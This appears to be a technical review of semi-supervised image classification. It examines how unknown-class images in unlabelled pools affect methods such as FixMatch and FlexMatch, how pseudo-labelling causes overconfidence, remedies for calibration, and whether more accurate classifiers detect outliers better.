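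He, Dong and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*. Their test, RE-SSL, avoids the problem by keeping the known-class images fixed and only adding outliers. On CIFAR-10, the first five classes were known, with 100 labels in total, and the other five supplied up to 25,000 outliers. On CIFAR-100, 50 classes were known, with 1,000 labels in total. Each result is an average over three seeds.

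The table gives accuracy on the known classes, in percent, with no outliers and with all of them.

| Method | CIFAR-10, none | CIFAR-10, all | CIFAR-100, none | CIFAR-100, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 61.7 | 61.7 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 | 65.4 | 42.1 | 41.3 |
| Π-model | 66.7 | 63.0 | 42.4 | 42.0 |
| UDA | 64.5 | 55.2 | 38.0 | 39.6 |
| FixMatch | 61.2 | 36.5 | 44.1 | 17.6 |
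| FlexMatch | 77.0 | 63.8 | 44.3 | 31.7 |
| FreeMatch | 76.0 | 44.0 | 45.5 | 35.4 |
| SoftMatch | 76.4 | 60.7 | 45.5 | 40.8 |

In He and colleagues' results table, FixMatch and the three methods that build on it all lost between 5 and 32 points of accuracy on both datasets when the unlabelled images included unknown classes. UDA improved on CIFAR-100, but it was less accurate than training on the labelled images alone, both with and without the unknown classes. The abstract's conclusion that unknown classes do not necessarily harm accuracy and may even improve it is therefore true, but much more reassuring than the full results.

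He and colleagues measure robustness mainly by the slope of a line fitted to accuracy as outliers increase. Two of the flattest lines on CIFAR-10 belong to ICT, which trains on blended images, and UASD, which was designed for unlabelled data that contains outliers. At every outlier level, including zero, the accuracy of both methods stayed within half a point of that of the network trained only on labelled images, so they had almost no benefit from the unlabelled images to lose.

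When the unlabelled images included every outlier, Pseudo-Label, the Π-model and FlexMatch were still more accurate on CIFAR-10 than training on the labelled images alone, but no method in the table was more accurate on CIFAR-100.

The FixMatch results need particular caution because, even without outliers, FixMatch only equalled the labels-only network on CIFAR-10, although it had 100 labels for five classes. In Sohn and colleagues' original tests, it reached 88.6% with 40 labels for ten classes. Something in the new set-up, perhaps the network or the training settings, hurt its performance, so a properly trained FixMatch might not lose 25 points when outliers are added.

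The same problem affects the clearest evidence that outliers can help. Adding 5,000 photographs of trucks raised FixMatch's accuracy from 61.2% to 71.0%, and adding 5,000 images of a single handwritten digit raised it to about 70%. But FlexMatch's accuracy fell from 77.0% on the clean pool to 65.8% with the trucks and about 61% with the digits. On AG News, a set of news articles, FlexMatch rose from 73.4% to 86.7%, but it climbed to 95.7% and dropped to 80.3% in between, so the increase could easily be noise.

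He et al. also fixed the number of outliers and varied the number of known-class images. FlexMatch's accuracy was 62.6% with no known-class images in the pool, 71.8% with 5,000, 74.9% with 10,000 and 75.6% with 25,000. This supports their objection, since removing known-class images does lower accuracy. But most of the loss came when the last 5,000 were removed, so the older experiments may have exaggerated the harm from outliers only slightly at moderate contamination and much more at high contamination.

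On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, with 5,000 labels, FixMatch's accuracy fell only from 28.2% to 25.4% when the unlabelled images included unknown classes. However, every method scored below 30% on this dataset, so accuracy had little room to fall.

### Near and far outliers

Chen and colleagues used the same principle for *C-Score*. All ten CIFAR-10 classes were known, with 40 labels, and the pool always contained the 50,000 training images. They added outliers to make up to half of the pool. The table gives the average accuracy over five seeds, in percent, for a clean pool and for pools with 50% outliers from a single source.

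| Method | Clean | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | SVHN | MNIST | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 71.3 | 62.5 | 63.4 | 70.5 | 67.8 | 69.0 |
| FlexMatch | 79.2 | 64.3 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.5 | 71.0 |
| SoftMatch | 72.7 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 68.8 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

A fourth method had results close to FixMatch's. It is called DS3L in the paper, but it weights images by their similarity to class centres, and Guo and colleagues' method of that name works differently.

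Near-OOD images did the most harm. Standard deviations are between 2 and 6 points, so many of the smaller differences are uncertain, but FlexMatch's fall from 79.2% to 64.3% is too large to be chance. FixMatch's accuracy also fell steadily as the share of CIFAR-100 images rose, from 71.0% at 10% to 67.0% at 30% and 62.5% at 50%. The STL-10 results are harder to interpret because nine of its ten labelled classes also occur in CIFAR-10, so some of the supposed outliers probably belong to known classes.

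FlexMatch lost 8 to 10 points even when the outliers were digits and noise. Its threshold rule may be part of the reason, because thresholds stay low while many images have never reached 0.95 confidence. If 50,000 outliers never reach it and 5,000 images are confidently labelled "cat", the threshold for cats is 0.05, so every image that the network labels "cat" passes. Without outliers, the number of images that have never reached 0.95 falls during training and the threshold rises again.

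The study has no labels-only baseline, but in Sohn and colleagues' tests the same type of network reached only about 35% accuracy with 40 labels and no unlabelled images. Even the worst result in the table is far above that, so adding unlabelled images, half of them from unknown classes, was probably still much better than adding none.

### Can stable accuracy hide a problem?

The main argument of *C-Score* is that accuracy can stay the same while training goes wrong in other ways. Chen and colleagues call this *accuracy masking*, and they track it with five measures:

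- Pseudo-label entropy is the average entropy of the predictions on unlabelled images.
- Class concentration is Σ p̄ᵢ log(K p̄ᵢ), where p̄ᵢ is the average probability of class i over the unlabelled images and K is the number of classes. It is zero when the network uses all classes equally.
- Semantic drift is the distance between the average logits of a class's labelled images and those of the unlabelled images confidently assigned to it.
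- Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the labelled and unlabelled losses in the last layer.
- Filtration failure is the share of outliers that pass the confidence threshold, divided by the share of known-class images that pass. It requires knowing which images are outliers.

Class concentration showed the effect of unknown classes most clearly. When 50% of the unlabelled images were house numbers from SVHN, FixMatch's accuracy fell by less than a point, but its class concentration rose from 0.14 to 0.55. Semantic drift hardly changed, and gradient alignment stayed near zero throughout.

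The rise does not necessarily mean that the network became worse at classifying known classes, because the average includes its predictions on the outliers. Suppose it labels every house number "ship" and correctly labels the CIFAR-10 half of the pool, which is spread evenly over the ten classes. The average probability is then 0.55 for "ship" and 0.05 for each other class, which gives a class concentration of 0.63. This is higher than the measured value, even though the network made no mistakes on known classes.

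The crowding does matter for outlier detection. When house numbers made up 30% of the unlabelled pool, the average entropy of FixMatch's predictions over the whole pool was 0.17. The average for the house numbers alone could therefore be at most 0.56, compared with 2.30 for a prediction spread evenly over ten classes. The network was giving house numbers fairly definite labels, while its accuracy was 73.4%, slightly higher than with a clean pool.

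Filtration failure is less informative. SoftMatch has no threshold, yet its logged filtration failure is 0.031 or 0.032 for every source of outliers, so it is unclear what the number measures.

Several of the paper's other claims are weaker than they sound:

- Accuracy was not stable for every method. With 50% house numbers, FlexMatch lost almost 10 points and SoftMatch about 4. Even FixMatch's small loss is uncertain, as the difference between its two averages has a standard error of about 3 points.
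- The accuracy figures are the highest that each network reached on the test set during training, while the five measures are averages over the last ten epochs. If a network peaked early and then got worse, its accuracy would look stable beside deteriorating measures. Some of the masking could come from this mismatch.
- Chen and colleagues write that the confidence threshold largely keeps out texture images, which did no measurable harm. But they tested textures only at 10% of the pool, because the dataset is small, and 10% of CIFAR-100 images did no clear harm to FixMatch either. By their own measure, textures passed the threshold more often than CIFAR-100 images did.

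### Filtering the pool before training

*USE*, by Chen and colleagues, instead removes outliers before semi-supervised training begins. It first trains a network on the labelled images alone and computes the entropy of the network's prediction for every unlabelled image. It then compares the distribution of these entropies with a uniform one. For K classes, entropy ranges from 0 to log K, so the uniform density is 1 / log K, or 0.22 for 100 classes. The cut-off is the first entropy at which the measured density falls below this value, and *USE* discards every image with a higher entropy. This adds about 5% to the training time.

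On CIFAR-100, most known-class images had low entropy and most house numbers had high entropy, but Tiny ImageNet photographs were spread almost evenly. A single entropy cut-off therefore leaves many near-OOD images in the pool and can also discard difficult images from the known classes.

The results are mixed, although the abstract describes the gains as consistent. With 200 labels and house numbers as outliers, filtering raised MixMatch's average accuracy from 54.3% to 66.0%, but lowered FixMatch's from 67.8% to 66.9% and UDA's from 71.6% to 70.3%. FixMatch and UDA already ignore images whose predictions have low confidence, so they need a filter less.

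With 1,000 labels, filtering improved every method's average. Part of this gain is suspect, because the unfiltered methods did worse on a pool with no outliers than on one with 20%. FixMatch, for example, had 79.4% accuracy with no outliers and 84.9% with 20% Tiny ImageNet images. Without the clean pool, FixMatch's gain on Tiny ImageNet falls from 1.8 points to 0.9.

### Why the results differ

How much accuracy suffers seems to depend heavily on the starting network and the number of labels. *USE* used pretrained vision transformers, and FixMatch with 200 labels lost only 3.5 points when 80% of the unlabelled pool was Tiny ImageNet. It gained 2 points when 80% was images of house numbers. Better initial features probably make more of the early pseudo-labels correct. More labels should have a similar effect, and FixMatch has kept its accuracy on a contaminated CIFAR-10 pool with 4,000 labels.

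Training length also affects the comparison. In the short CIFAR-10 runs of *C-Score*, the network trained on each known-class image about 460 times with a clean pool but only 230 times when half the pool was outliers, even though the number of known-class images was the same. This dilution can't explain all of the harm from CIFAR-100 images, because images of house numbers diluted the pool just as much and reduced FixMatch's accuracy far less. The dilution would probably matter less in a run of a million steps.

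The effect of outliers depends partly on where they lie. Zhao, Killamsetty and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning with Out of Distribution Data*, trained small networks on two interlocking crescents of points and added outliers in different places. Outliers close to the boundary between the classes moved it, while distant ones had little effect unless the network used batch normalisation.

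Batch normalisation rescales each feature using its mean and variance over the current batch. If a feature averages 0 on known-class images and 10 on outliers, its mean over a batch with equal numbers of each is 5. The network subtracts 5 from every image's value, so later layers receive different values for known-class images than they would without the outliers. Zhao and colleagues reduced this effect by giving suspected outliers less weight in the mean and variance.

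Batch normalisation may help to explain why the studies disagree about which outliers are worse. In *C-Score*, near-OOD images did more harm than far-OOD images. But when He and colleagues added 5,000 images from a single unknown class, FlexMatch's accuracy was 64% to 68% with CIFAR-10 classes and 59% to 62% with handwritten digits. Neither study varied batch normalisation, so this explanation is untested in both.

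Results were more favourable for facial expressions. Roy and Etemad (2023) compared 11 methods in *Exploring the Boundaries of Semi-Supervised Facial Expression Recognition* and found that semi-supervised training beat training on the labelled images alone, even when the unlabelled pool consisted of celebrity photographs not selected for expression. FixMatch was the best method on clean pools but did poorly on the others, where ReMixMatch was best. However, many of the celebrities probably had one of the known expressions, so this pool may have contained fewer true outliers than those in the CIFAR experiments.

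The same contamination ratio can describe very different pools. He et al. define the ratio as the share of the 25,000 available outliers that they added, not the share of outliers in the pool. Their main CIFAR-10 pool seems to have held about 5,000 known-class images, because its results almost exactly match those from a second experiment with that number. If so, outliers make up half the pool at a ratio of 0.2 and 83% at a ratio of 1.

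| Study | Known-class images as contamination rises | Outliers in the pool at a ratio of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver and colleagues | Fewer classes and fewer images | 50% |
| Guo and colleagues | Fewer images | 50% |
| He and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Fixed | About 71% |
| *C-Score* | Fixed | 50% |
| *USE* | Fixed | 50% |

At a ratio of 0.5, He and colleagues' pool has about 2.5 outliers per known-class image, compared with one in *C-Score* and *USE*. So comparing the studies at the same ratio makes the methods He and colleagues tested look more fragile than they are.

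## What does pseudo-labelling do to a network's confidence?

Training on pseudo-labels makes a network more confident, even about images it classifies wrongly. Each update on an unlabelled image raises the probability of the class the network predicted, whether or not that prediction is correct. As a result, the network's confidence on the known classes usually exceeds its accuracy. The effect on outlier detection is harder to predict, because detection depends on how the scores of outliers compare with those of familiar images.

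### Measuring calibration

A network is perfectly calibrated if its confidence equals its chance of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, of which 80 should be correct. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the test images into groups by confidence, usually 10 or 15 of them, and compute

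ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · | accuracy of group m − average confidence of group m |

where nₘ is the number of images in group m and n is the total. Suppose a network classifies 60 images with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 48 of them right (80%), and classifies another 40 with a confidence of 0.65 and gets 22 right (55%). The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13, or 13%.

This network has an average confidence of 83% and an accuracy of 70%, so the difference is 13 percentage points, the same as its ECE. The difference equals the ECE whenever a network is overconfident in every group. ECE can therefore fall because confidence went down or because accuracy went up, which affects how to interpret several of the results below.

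Ordinary supervised networks are often overconfident too. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 4.6% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 16.5% for the same design on CIFAR-100. After a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still reduce the loss by making the network more confident. In one of their CIFAR-100 runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on test images got worse. Accuracy can therefore improve while calibration worsens, even when every label is correct.

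### Why the pseudo-label loss pushes towards certainty

Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *Do not trust what you trust*, trace the overconfidence of pseudo-labelling to the form of its loss. In FixMatch, each unlabelled image that passes the threshold adds −log p(ŷ) to the loss. Here ŷ is the most probable class for the weak view, and p is the prediction for the strong view. If the most probable class for the strong view is also ŷ, then p(ŷ) is simply the largest probability in p. The total over the images that pass is therefore

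L = −Σ log p(ŷ) − Σ log maxₖ pₖ

with the first sum over images whose two views disagree about the class and the second over images whose views agree.

The quantity −log maxₖ pₖ is the *min-entropy* of a prediction. It is never larger than the Shannon entropy. For a prediction of (0.6, 0.4), the min-entropy is 0.51 and the Shannon entropy is 0.67. Both reach zero only when one class has all the probability, so reducing either drives the network towards certainty.

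The second sum contains only the network's own predictions. Suppose a photograph shows a horse, but the network labels the weak view "deer" with a probability of 0.97 and the strong view "deer" with 0.60. The loss is 0.51, and the update raises the logit for "deer" relative to the others. The update would be the same if the photograph showed a deer. When the two views disagree, the update instead moves the prediction for the strong view away from its first choice, which helps if the weak view's label is the better of the two.

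Mishra and colleagues found that predictions for the different views soon matched on more than 80% of the unlabelled images that FixMatch, FlexMatch and FreeMatch used. They conclude that training with these methods is roughly equivalent to supervised training plus a term that minimises min-entropy. *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results* (2026) makes a similar argument about medical scans, where a network assigns a class to every small part of the image. The paper adds that confidence alone cannot reveal the resulting errors.

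A correct pseudo-label gives the same loss as a human label, so training on either pushes the network towards certainty. Pseudo-labelling also pushes it towards certainty on images whose pseudo-labels are wrong, which is how confirmation bias leads to overconfidence.

### How strong is the push?

The size of the push depends on how confident the network already is. With two classes and a top probability of p, min-entropy pulls the top logit upwards with a strength of 1 − p, as Lee's pseudo-label loss does. Raising the top logit increases p at a rate of p(1 − p), so differentiating Shannon entropy gives a pull of

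p(1 − p) · log(p / (1 − p))

| Top probability for the strong view | Pull from min-entropy | Pull from Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Mishra and colleagues describe min-entropy as more aggressive than Shannon entropy, especially early in training, when most predictions are uncertain. The table supports this for probabilities below about 0.78, but above that Shannon entropy has the larger gradient. Their argument therefore matters most when the network is unsure about the strong view.

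A confidence threshold of 0.95 does not rule that out, because FixMatch applies the threshold only to the weak view. The horse in the example passes with a confidence of 0.97, and its strong view then exerts a pull of 0.40 towards "deer". Strong augmentation is meant to make images hard to classify, so such cases should be common early in training.

The pull towards higher confidence also never reaches zero. At a probability of 0.99 it is only 0.01, but it can add up over the roughly one million steps of a standard FixMatch run. Weight decay is the main force opposing it. Guo and colleagues found that increasing weight decay improved the calibration of supervised networks, even beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy.

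### Evidence from trained networks

On CIFAR-100, Mishra and colleagues found that FixMatch, FlexMatch and FreeMatch were more accurate but worse calibrated than a network trained only on the few labelled images.

They also compared logits on STL-10, using the test images of a single class. In the supervised network, wrong-class logits reached about 7.5, and all logits lay between about −7 and 10. With FreeMatch, wrong-class logits reached nearly 12.5, and all logits lay between about −10 and 15. The wider range is more relevant than the higher wrong-class logits, since softmax confidence depends only on differences between logits. This result fits the derivation, but it comes from one class and one method, and the right-class logits grew as well.

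*CalibrateMix* (Rahman, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports overconfidence in convolutional networks trained from scratch. In its CIFAR-100 example, FixMatch and FlexMatch predictions with a confidence above 90% were right less than 65% of the time. Late in training, more than 13% of the unlabelled images still contributed wrong pseudo-labels.

In their main results on CIFAR-100, FixMatch with 25 labels per class had an error of 29.9% and an ECE of 21.2%, while a network trained with every true label had an error of 19.4% and an ECE of 6.8%. If both networks were overconfident in every confidence bin, their average confidences were about 91% and 87%, so FixMatch was slightly more confident despite being about ten points less accurate.

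### Do accuracy and calibration improve together?

Loh, Dangovski and colleagues (2022) seem to contradict this in *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning*. They varied FixMatch's confidence threshold on CIFAR-100 with 4,000 labels and found that the more accurate versions tended to be better calibrated. They saw the same trend in PAWS, which uses pseudo-labels without a threshold.

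They then tried to improve calibration directly by replacing the network's last layer with a Bayesian one, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. The code draws several sets of weights, averages their predictions to get the pseudo-label, and accepts it only if the predictions vary little. The table shows accuracy and ECE in percent.

| Method and benchmark | Ordinary last layer: accuracy / ECE | Bayesian last layer: accuracy / ECE |
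|---|---|---|
| FixMatch, CIFAR-10, 250 labels | 94.2 / 5.1 | 95.0 / 4.5 |
| FixMatch, CIFAR-100, 400 labels | 56.4 / 36.6 | 59.0 / 33.1 |
| UDA, CIFAR-100, 400 labels | 44.0 / 49.1 | 59.7 / 31.0 |

The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Mishra and colleagues compared networks with and without pseudo-labels, while Loh and colleagues compared networks that all used them. For example, a supervised network might have an accuracy of 50% and an average confidence of 60%, which gives an ECE of 10%. If pseudo-labelling raises its accuracy to 70% and its confidence to 97%, the ECE rises to 27%. If a better version of the method then reaches 75% accuracy with the same confidence, the ECE falls to 22%, which is still higher than the supervised network's 10%.

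The example also shows why the correlation that Loh and colleagues found is partly automatic. When a network's confidence is nearly always close to 100%, its ECE is close to its error rate. FixMatch had an error of 5.8% and an ECE of 5.1% on CIFAR-10, and UDA had an error of 56.0% and an ECE of 49.1% on CIFAR-100. Any change that makes such a network more accurate will also lower its ECE, even if its confidence stays the same. The Bayesian layer reduced UDA's ECE by 18.1 points, but accuracy rose by 15.7 points, so average confidence probably fell by only about 2 points. That version of UDA also sharpened its pseudo-labels much less, so the Bayesian layer may not account for all of the improvement.

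Tracking the networks during training gives better evidence that overconfidence harms accuracy. With 400 labels on CIFAR-100, FixMatch and ordinary UDA learned well at first, but then they became more confident, more of their accepted pseudo-labels were wrong, and their test accuracy fell. The Bayesian version kept improving. This fits the idea that overconfidence lets wrong labels past the threshold, but wrong labels also cause overconfidence, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

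### Reducing overconfidence

The simplest remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T after training:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Dividing the logits by a T above 1 makes predictions less confident. Any positive T keeps the logits in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that dividing by a positive number is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes a prediction. Guo and colleagues chose T to minimise the cross-entropy on held-out labelled images, and the ECE of their CIFAR-100 network fell from 16.5% to 1.3%.

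A semi-supervised learner may not have enough labels to choose T this way. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the network classifies every held-out image correctly, the best T by this criterion is zero, which makes the network completely certain of everything. A network with 95% accuracy has about a 13% chance of classifying 40 held-out images without a mistake. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding any T below 1, which prevents this failure but can leave an overconfident network unchanged. Temperature scaling after training also comes too late to improve the pseudo-labels.

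Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Confidence Scores and Thresholds in Pseudolabeling-based SSL* that better rules for choosing thresholds leave the overconfidence of the scores largely unchanged. Other remedies therefore change the training. In *Credal Self-Supervised Learning*, Lienen and Hüllermeier (2021) replace the hard pseudo-label with the set of all predictions that give the chosen class a probability of at least 1 − α. If α is 0.1, a prediction of 0.92 adds nothing to the loss, whereas entropy minimisation would keep pushing it upwards. They report better calibration than FixMatch achieves with its usual labels, and similar or higher accuracy.

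Mishra and colleagues add a penalty on large differences between logits:

λ Σₖ max(0, maxⱼ zⱼ − zₖ − m)

The margin m is the largest difference that goes unpenalised, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a margin of 6, logits of (9, 1, −1) have differences of 8 and 10, so the penalty before weighting by λ is 2 + 4 = 6. If every difference stayed within the margin, the confidence of a network with K classes could not exceed 1/(1 + (K − 1)e⁻ᵐ). For 100 classes and a margin of 6, that limit is 0.80. With 100 classes, any margin below about 7.5 would keep every image under FixMatch's threshold of 0.95 if no difference exceeded the margin, so the penalty has to allow some confident predictions.

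The penalty lowered the average ECE in all 18 tests on pretrained vision transformers, which covered three methods and six combinations of dataset and label budget. It lowered the average error in 16 of them. On STL-10 with 40 labels, FreeMatch's ECE fell from 10.5% to 3.7%. FixMatch's ECE fell from 10.3% to 7.8%, but its error rose from 16.1% to 17.6%. Each figure is an average over three runs, and many of the differences are within the variation between runs.

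They apply the penalty only to images whose two views agree, since only those contribute min-entropy, and write that extending it to the other images always does harm. In their tests, this was true of FlexMatch and FreeMatch on CIFAR-100. But for FixMatch with 200 labels, penalising all images lowered the ECE further, from 21.6% to 19.3%, and the error from 27.6% to 25.7%. Limiting logits may therefore help for reasons other than cancelling out min-entropy.

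Rahman and colleagues' CalibrateMix is a form of MixUp. Blending two randomly chosen images can combine two wrong pseudo-labels, so CalibrateMix always pairs a labelled image with an unlabelled one. It measures how easy each image is by the logit of its assigned class minus the largest other logit, averaged over training. It then blends easy labelled images with hard unlabelled ones, and hard labelled images with easy unlabelled ones, choosing pairs that look very different. The labelled image makes up 40% of each blend.

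The table compares the two remedies on CIFAR-100, with results in percent. The pairs use different networks and label budgets, so only the change within each pair is meaningful. The last column is accuracy plus ECE, which equals average confidence if the network is overconfident in every group.

| Training | Labels | Error | ECE | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 200 | 31.3 | 27.8 | 96.5 |
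| FixMatch with logit penalty | 200 | 27.6 | 21.6 | 94.0 |
| FixMatch | 2,500 | 29.9 | 21.2 | 91.3 |
| FixMatch with CalibrateMix | 2,500 | 28.3 | 12.7 | 84.3 |

More than half of the logit penalty's improvement in ECE comes from higher accuracy, while nearly all of CalibrateMix's improvement comes from lower confidence.

CalibrateMix did little in some other settings. With four labels per class, FixMatch's ECE on CIFAR-100 fell only from 35.9% to 35.4%, and on SVHN it was about 1% with or without CalibrateMix. Random MixUp also achieved much of the gain in the table, with an ECE of 14.8% and a lower error of 27.2%. Careful pairing seems to matter more when labels are scarce. With four labels per class on CIFAR-100, random MixUp raised FixMatch's error from 44.5% to 50.5%, while with CalibrateMix it was 44.1%.

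Softening the targets by a fixed amount can also lower confidence too far. Rahman and colleagues tried label smoothing, which in their setup reduces the target probability from 1 to 0.91 when there are ten classes. It cut SoftMatch's ECE from 19.6% to 7.9% on CIFAR-100 with 25 labels per class, but raised it from 2.2% to 7.0% on CIFAR-10 with 400 labels per class. SoftMatch was already about 96% accurate on CIFAR-10, so label smoothing probably made it underconfident.

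### Why calibration does not settle detection

ECE compares confidence with accuracy, and researchers normally compute it on test images from the known classes. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test images come from the same distribution, so we can't infer anything about outliers from a low ECE. Calibration can worsen even when only the appearance of known classes changes. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier work in which both accuracy and calibration worsened under distribution shift.

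A network can be well calibrated but poor at detecting outliers, or the reverse. A network that gives every image a confidence of 0.8, and classifies 80% of familiar images correctly, has an ECE of zero. If it also gives every outlier 0.8, confidence cannot separate the two groups, and the AUROC is 0.5. Another network gives every familiar image 0.99 but classifies only 70% of them correctly, and gives every outlier 0.90. Its ECE is 29%, but its AUROC is 1 because every familiar image gets a higher confidence than every outlier.

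There is also a mathematical reason to expect high confidence far from the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α eventually moves it into one region, where it stays. From then on, the differences between logits grow linearly with α.

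Suppose the top logit exceeds the only other one by 0.3α. The confidence is then 0.57 at α = 1, 0.95 at α = 10 and 0.9999 at α = 30. By the theorem, confidence approaches 1 in this way for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have linear functions with the same gradient in any region. Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because dividing the logits by T only means that α has to be T times larger to reach the same confidence.

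Real images have a limited range of pixel values, so they cannot be scaled up forever and the theorem does not apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested images within that range. They scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixel values to the normal range. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images.

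Ordinary outliers gave less extreme results. The next table shows the same kind of network's average confidence, and the AUROC when confidence is the detection score. The last two columns are for a network that Hein and colleagues also trained to be uncertain about noise images, including versions altered to provoke high confidence.

| Test images | Confidence, ordinary training | AUROC | Confidence, noise training | AUROC |
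|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | – | 0.948 | – |
| SVHN | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.263 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.764 | 0.852 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.827 | 0.100 | 1.000 |

The ordinary network was 91.1% accurate on CIFAR-10, and its average confidence was only about 4 points higher. On CIFAR-100, where none of its predictions could be correct, its average confidence was 76%. Training with noise barely changed accuracy or average confidence on CIFAR-10. It greatly improved the detection of house numbers but not of CIFAR-100 images. A calibration test on CIFAR-10 would probably not have revealed either result.

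### Fixing calibration without changing detection

Temperature scaling can improve calibration while leaving detection unchanged. Suppose a three-class network produces the logits below for two kinds of familiar dog photograph, A and B, and for a truck. It correctly classifies about 79% of photographs like A and about 69% of those like B.

| Image | Logits | Confidence | Logits with T = 4 | Confidence with T = 4 |
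|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog A | (8, 0, 0) | 0.999 | (2, 0, 0) | 0.79 |
| Dog B | (6, 0, 0) | 0.995 | (1.5, 0, 0) | 0.69 |
| Truck | (7, 0, 0) | 0.998 | (1.75, 0, 0) | 0.74 |

If the two kinds of dog photograph are equally common, the ECE falls from about 26% to zero. But the truck's maximum logit is between those of the dogs before and after, so the AUROC stays at 0.5. Multiplying or dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking by maximum logit. So if pseudo-labelling only doubled every logit, the network would become much more confident, but a maximum-logit detector would work exactly as well as before.

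Changing the softmax temperature T can change how images rank by confidence when there are more than two classes. At T = 1, logits of (12, 8, 0) give a confidence of 0.982, and logits of (5, 0, 0) give 0.987. At T = 4, the confidences are 0.71 and 0.64, so the order reverses. Whether such reversals help or harm detection depends on which images are outliers.

Pseudo-labelling does more than rescale the logits. If the unlabelled pool contains out-of-distribution images, a truck that passes the confidence threshold as a horse is trained towards certainty just as a real horse is. This can reduce the difference in confidence that a detector needs to separate the two. *CaliMatch* (2025) therefore calibrates an outlier detector as well as the classifier.

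## Does a more accurate classifier detect unfamiliar inputs better?

A more accurate classifier usually detects unfamiliar inputs better, but not always. This link appears among ordinary supervised networks, partly because confidence-based detectors often give misclassified images and outliers similar scores, and a more accurate network misclassifies fewer images. The link weakens among the most accurate networks, and some of the training methods used to produce them make detection worse.

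### Evidence that accuracy helps

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) found that networks that classified their known classes more accurately also tended to detect unfamiliar classes better. The researchers trained small networks on part of a dataset, such as six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and used the remaining classes as outliers. They compared three methods on several datasets, with five different choices of known classes for each. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line.

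That figure probably overstates the effect of accuracy. The datasets range from handwritten digits to Tiny ImageNet photographs, and any method tends to have both higher accuracy and a higher AUROC on an easy dataset.

Their ImageNet experiment avoids this problem because every network has the same thousand known classes. The outliers came from two sets of a thousand other classes, an easy set far from the known classes in ImageNet's tree of categories and a hard set close to them. Across many network designs, the correlation between accuracy and outlier detection was 0.63 for the easy set and 0.88 for the hard set. Within the ResNet family, whose members differ mainly in size, it was at least 0.99 for both.

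Vaze and colleagues then tried to improve detection by improving the classifier, using longer training, stronger augmentation and label smoothing. With softmax confidence as the score, AUROC rose from 0.677 in an earlier paper to 0.901 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.577 to 0.827 on Tiny ImageNet. Switching to the maximum logit raised these to 0.936 and 0.830, which made the plain classifier competitive with specialised methods. Better training can therefore improve detection a great deal, but each of these techniques may also affect detection directly, so the higher accuracy may not have caused the gains.

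Classifiers with nearly equal accuracy can also differ in how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. In a test on bird species, a plain classifier had an accuracy of 86.2% and a specialised one 85.9%, but their AUROCs for detecting the easier unseen species were 0.883 and 0.835.

In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 public ImageNet classifiers, mainly with softmax confidence. For each classifier, they ranked a large set of classes outside its thousand known ones by its average confidence on 150 images of each. They then formed 11 groups of a thousand classes, from the easiest to the hardest for that classifier, and tested it on 50 other images per class.

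The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the classifiers, was 0.65 between accuracy and average AUROC. It was between 0.6 and 0.73 at all but the two hardest levels. At the hardest level, detection was close to chance. Every classifier labelled more than half the photographs of viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a known class that looks almost identical.

Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, the correlation between accuracy and detection fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. Some of that fall is expected, since a correlation usually shrinks when the range of accuracies is narrower. But in the same group, the correlation between detection and how well confidence separated a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones rose from 0.4–0.5 to 0.54–0.77.

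Both studies compare networks that differ in size, design and training all at once, so they can't isolate the effect of accuracy. Some of the networks had also been trained on the larger ImageNet collection, which supplied the outlier classes. Vaze and colleagues note this overlap for their vision transformer, which detected outliers better than its accuracy would predict.

### Why accuracy might improve detection

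Vaze and colleagues offer an explanation based on calibration. With unlimited data, cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when the network is perfectly calibrated. A network with lower test error should be closer to that minimum, so its confidence should be more reliable, and low confidence should be a better sign of an unfamiliar image.

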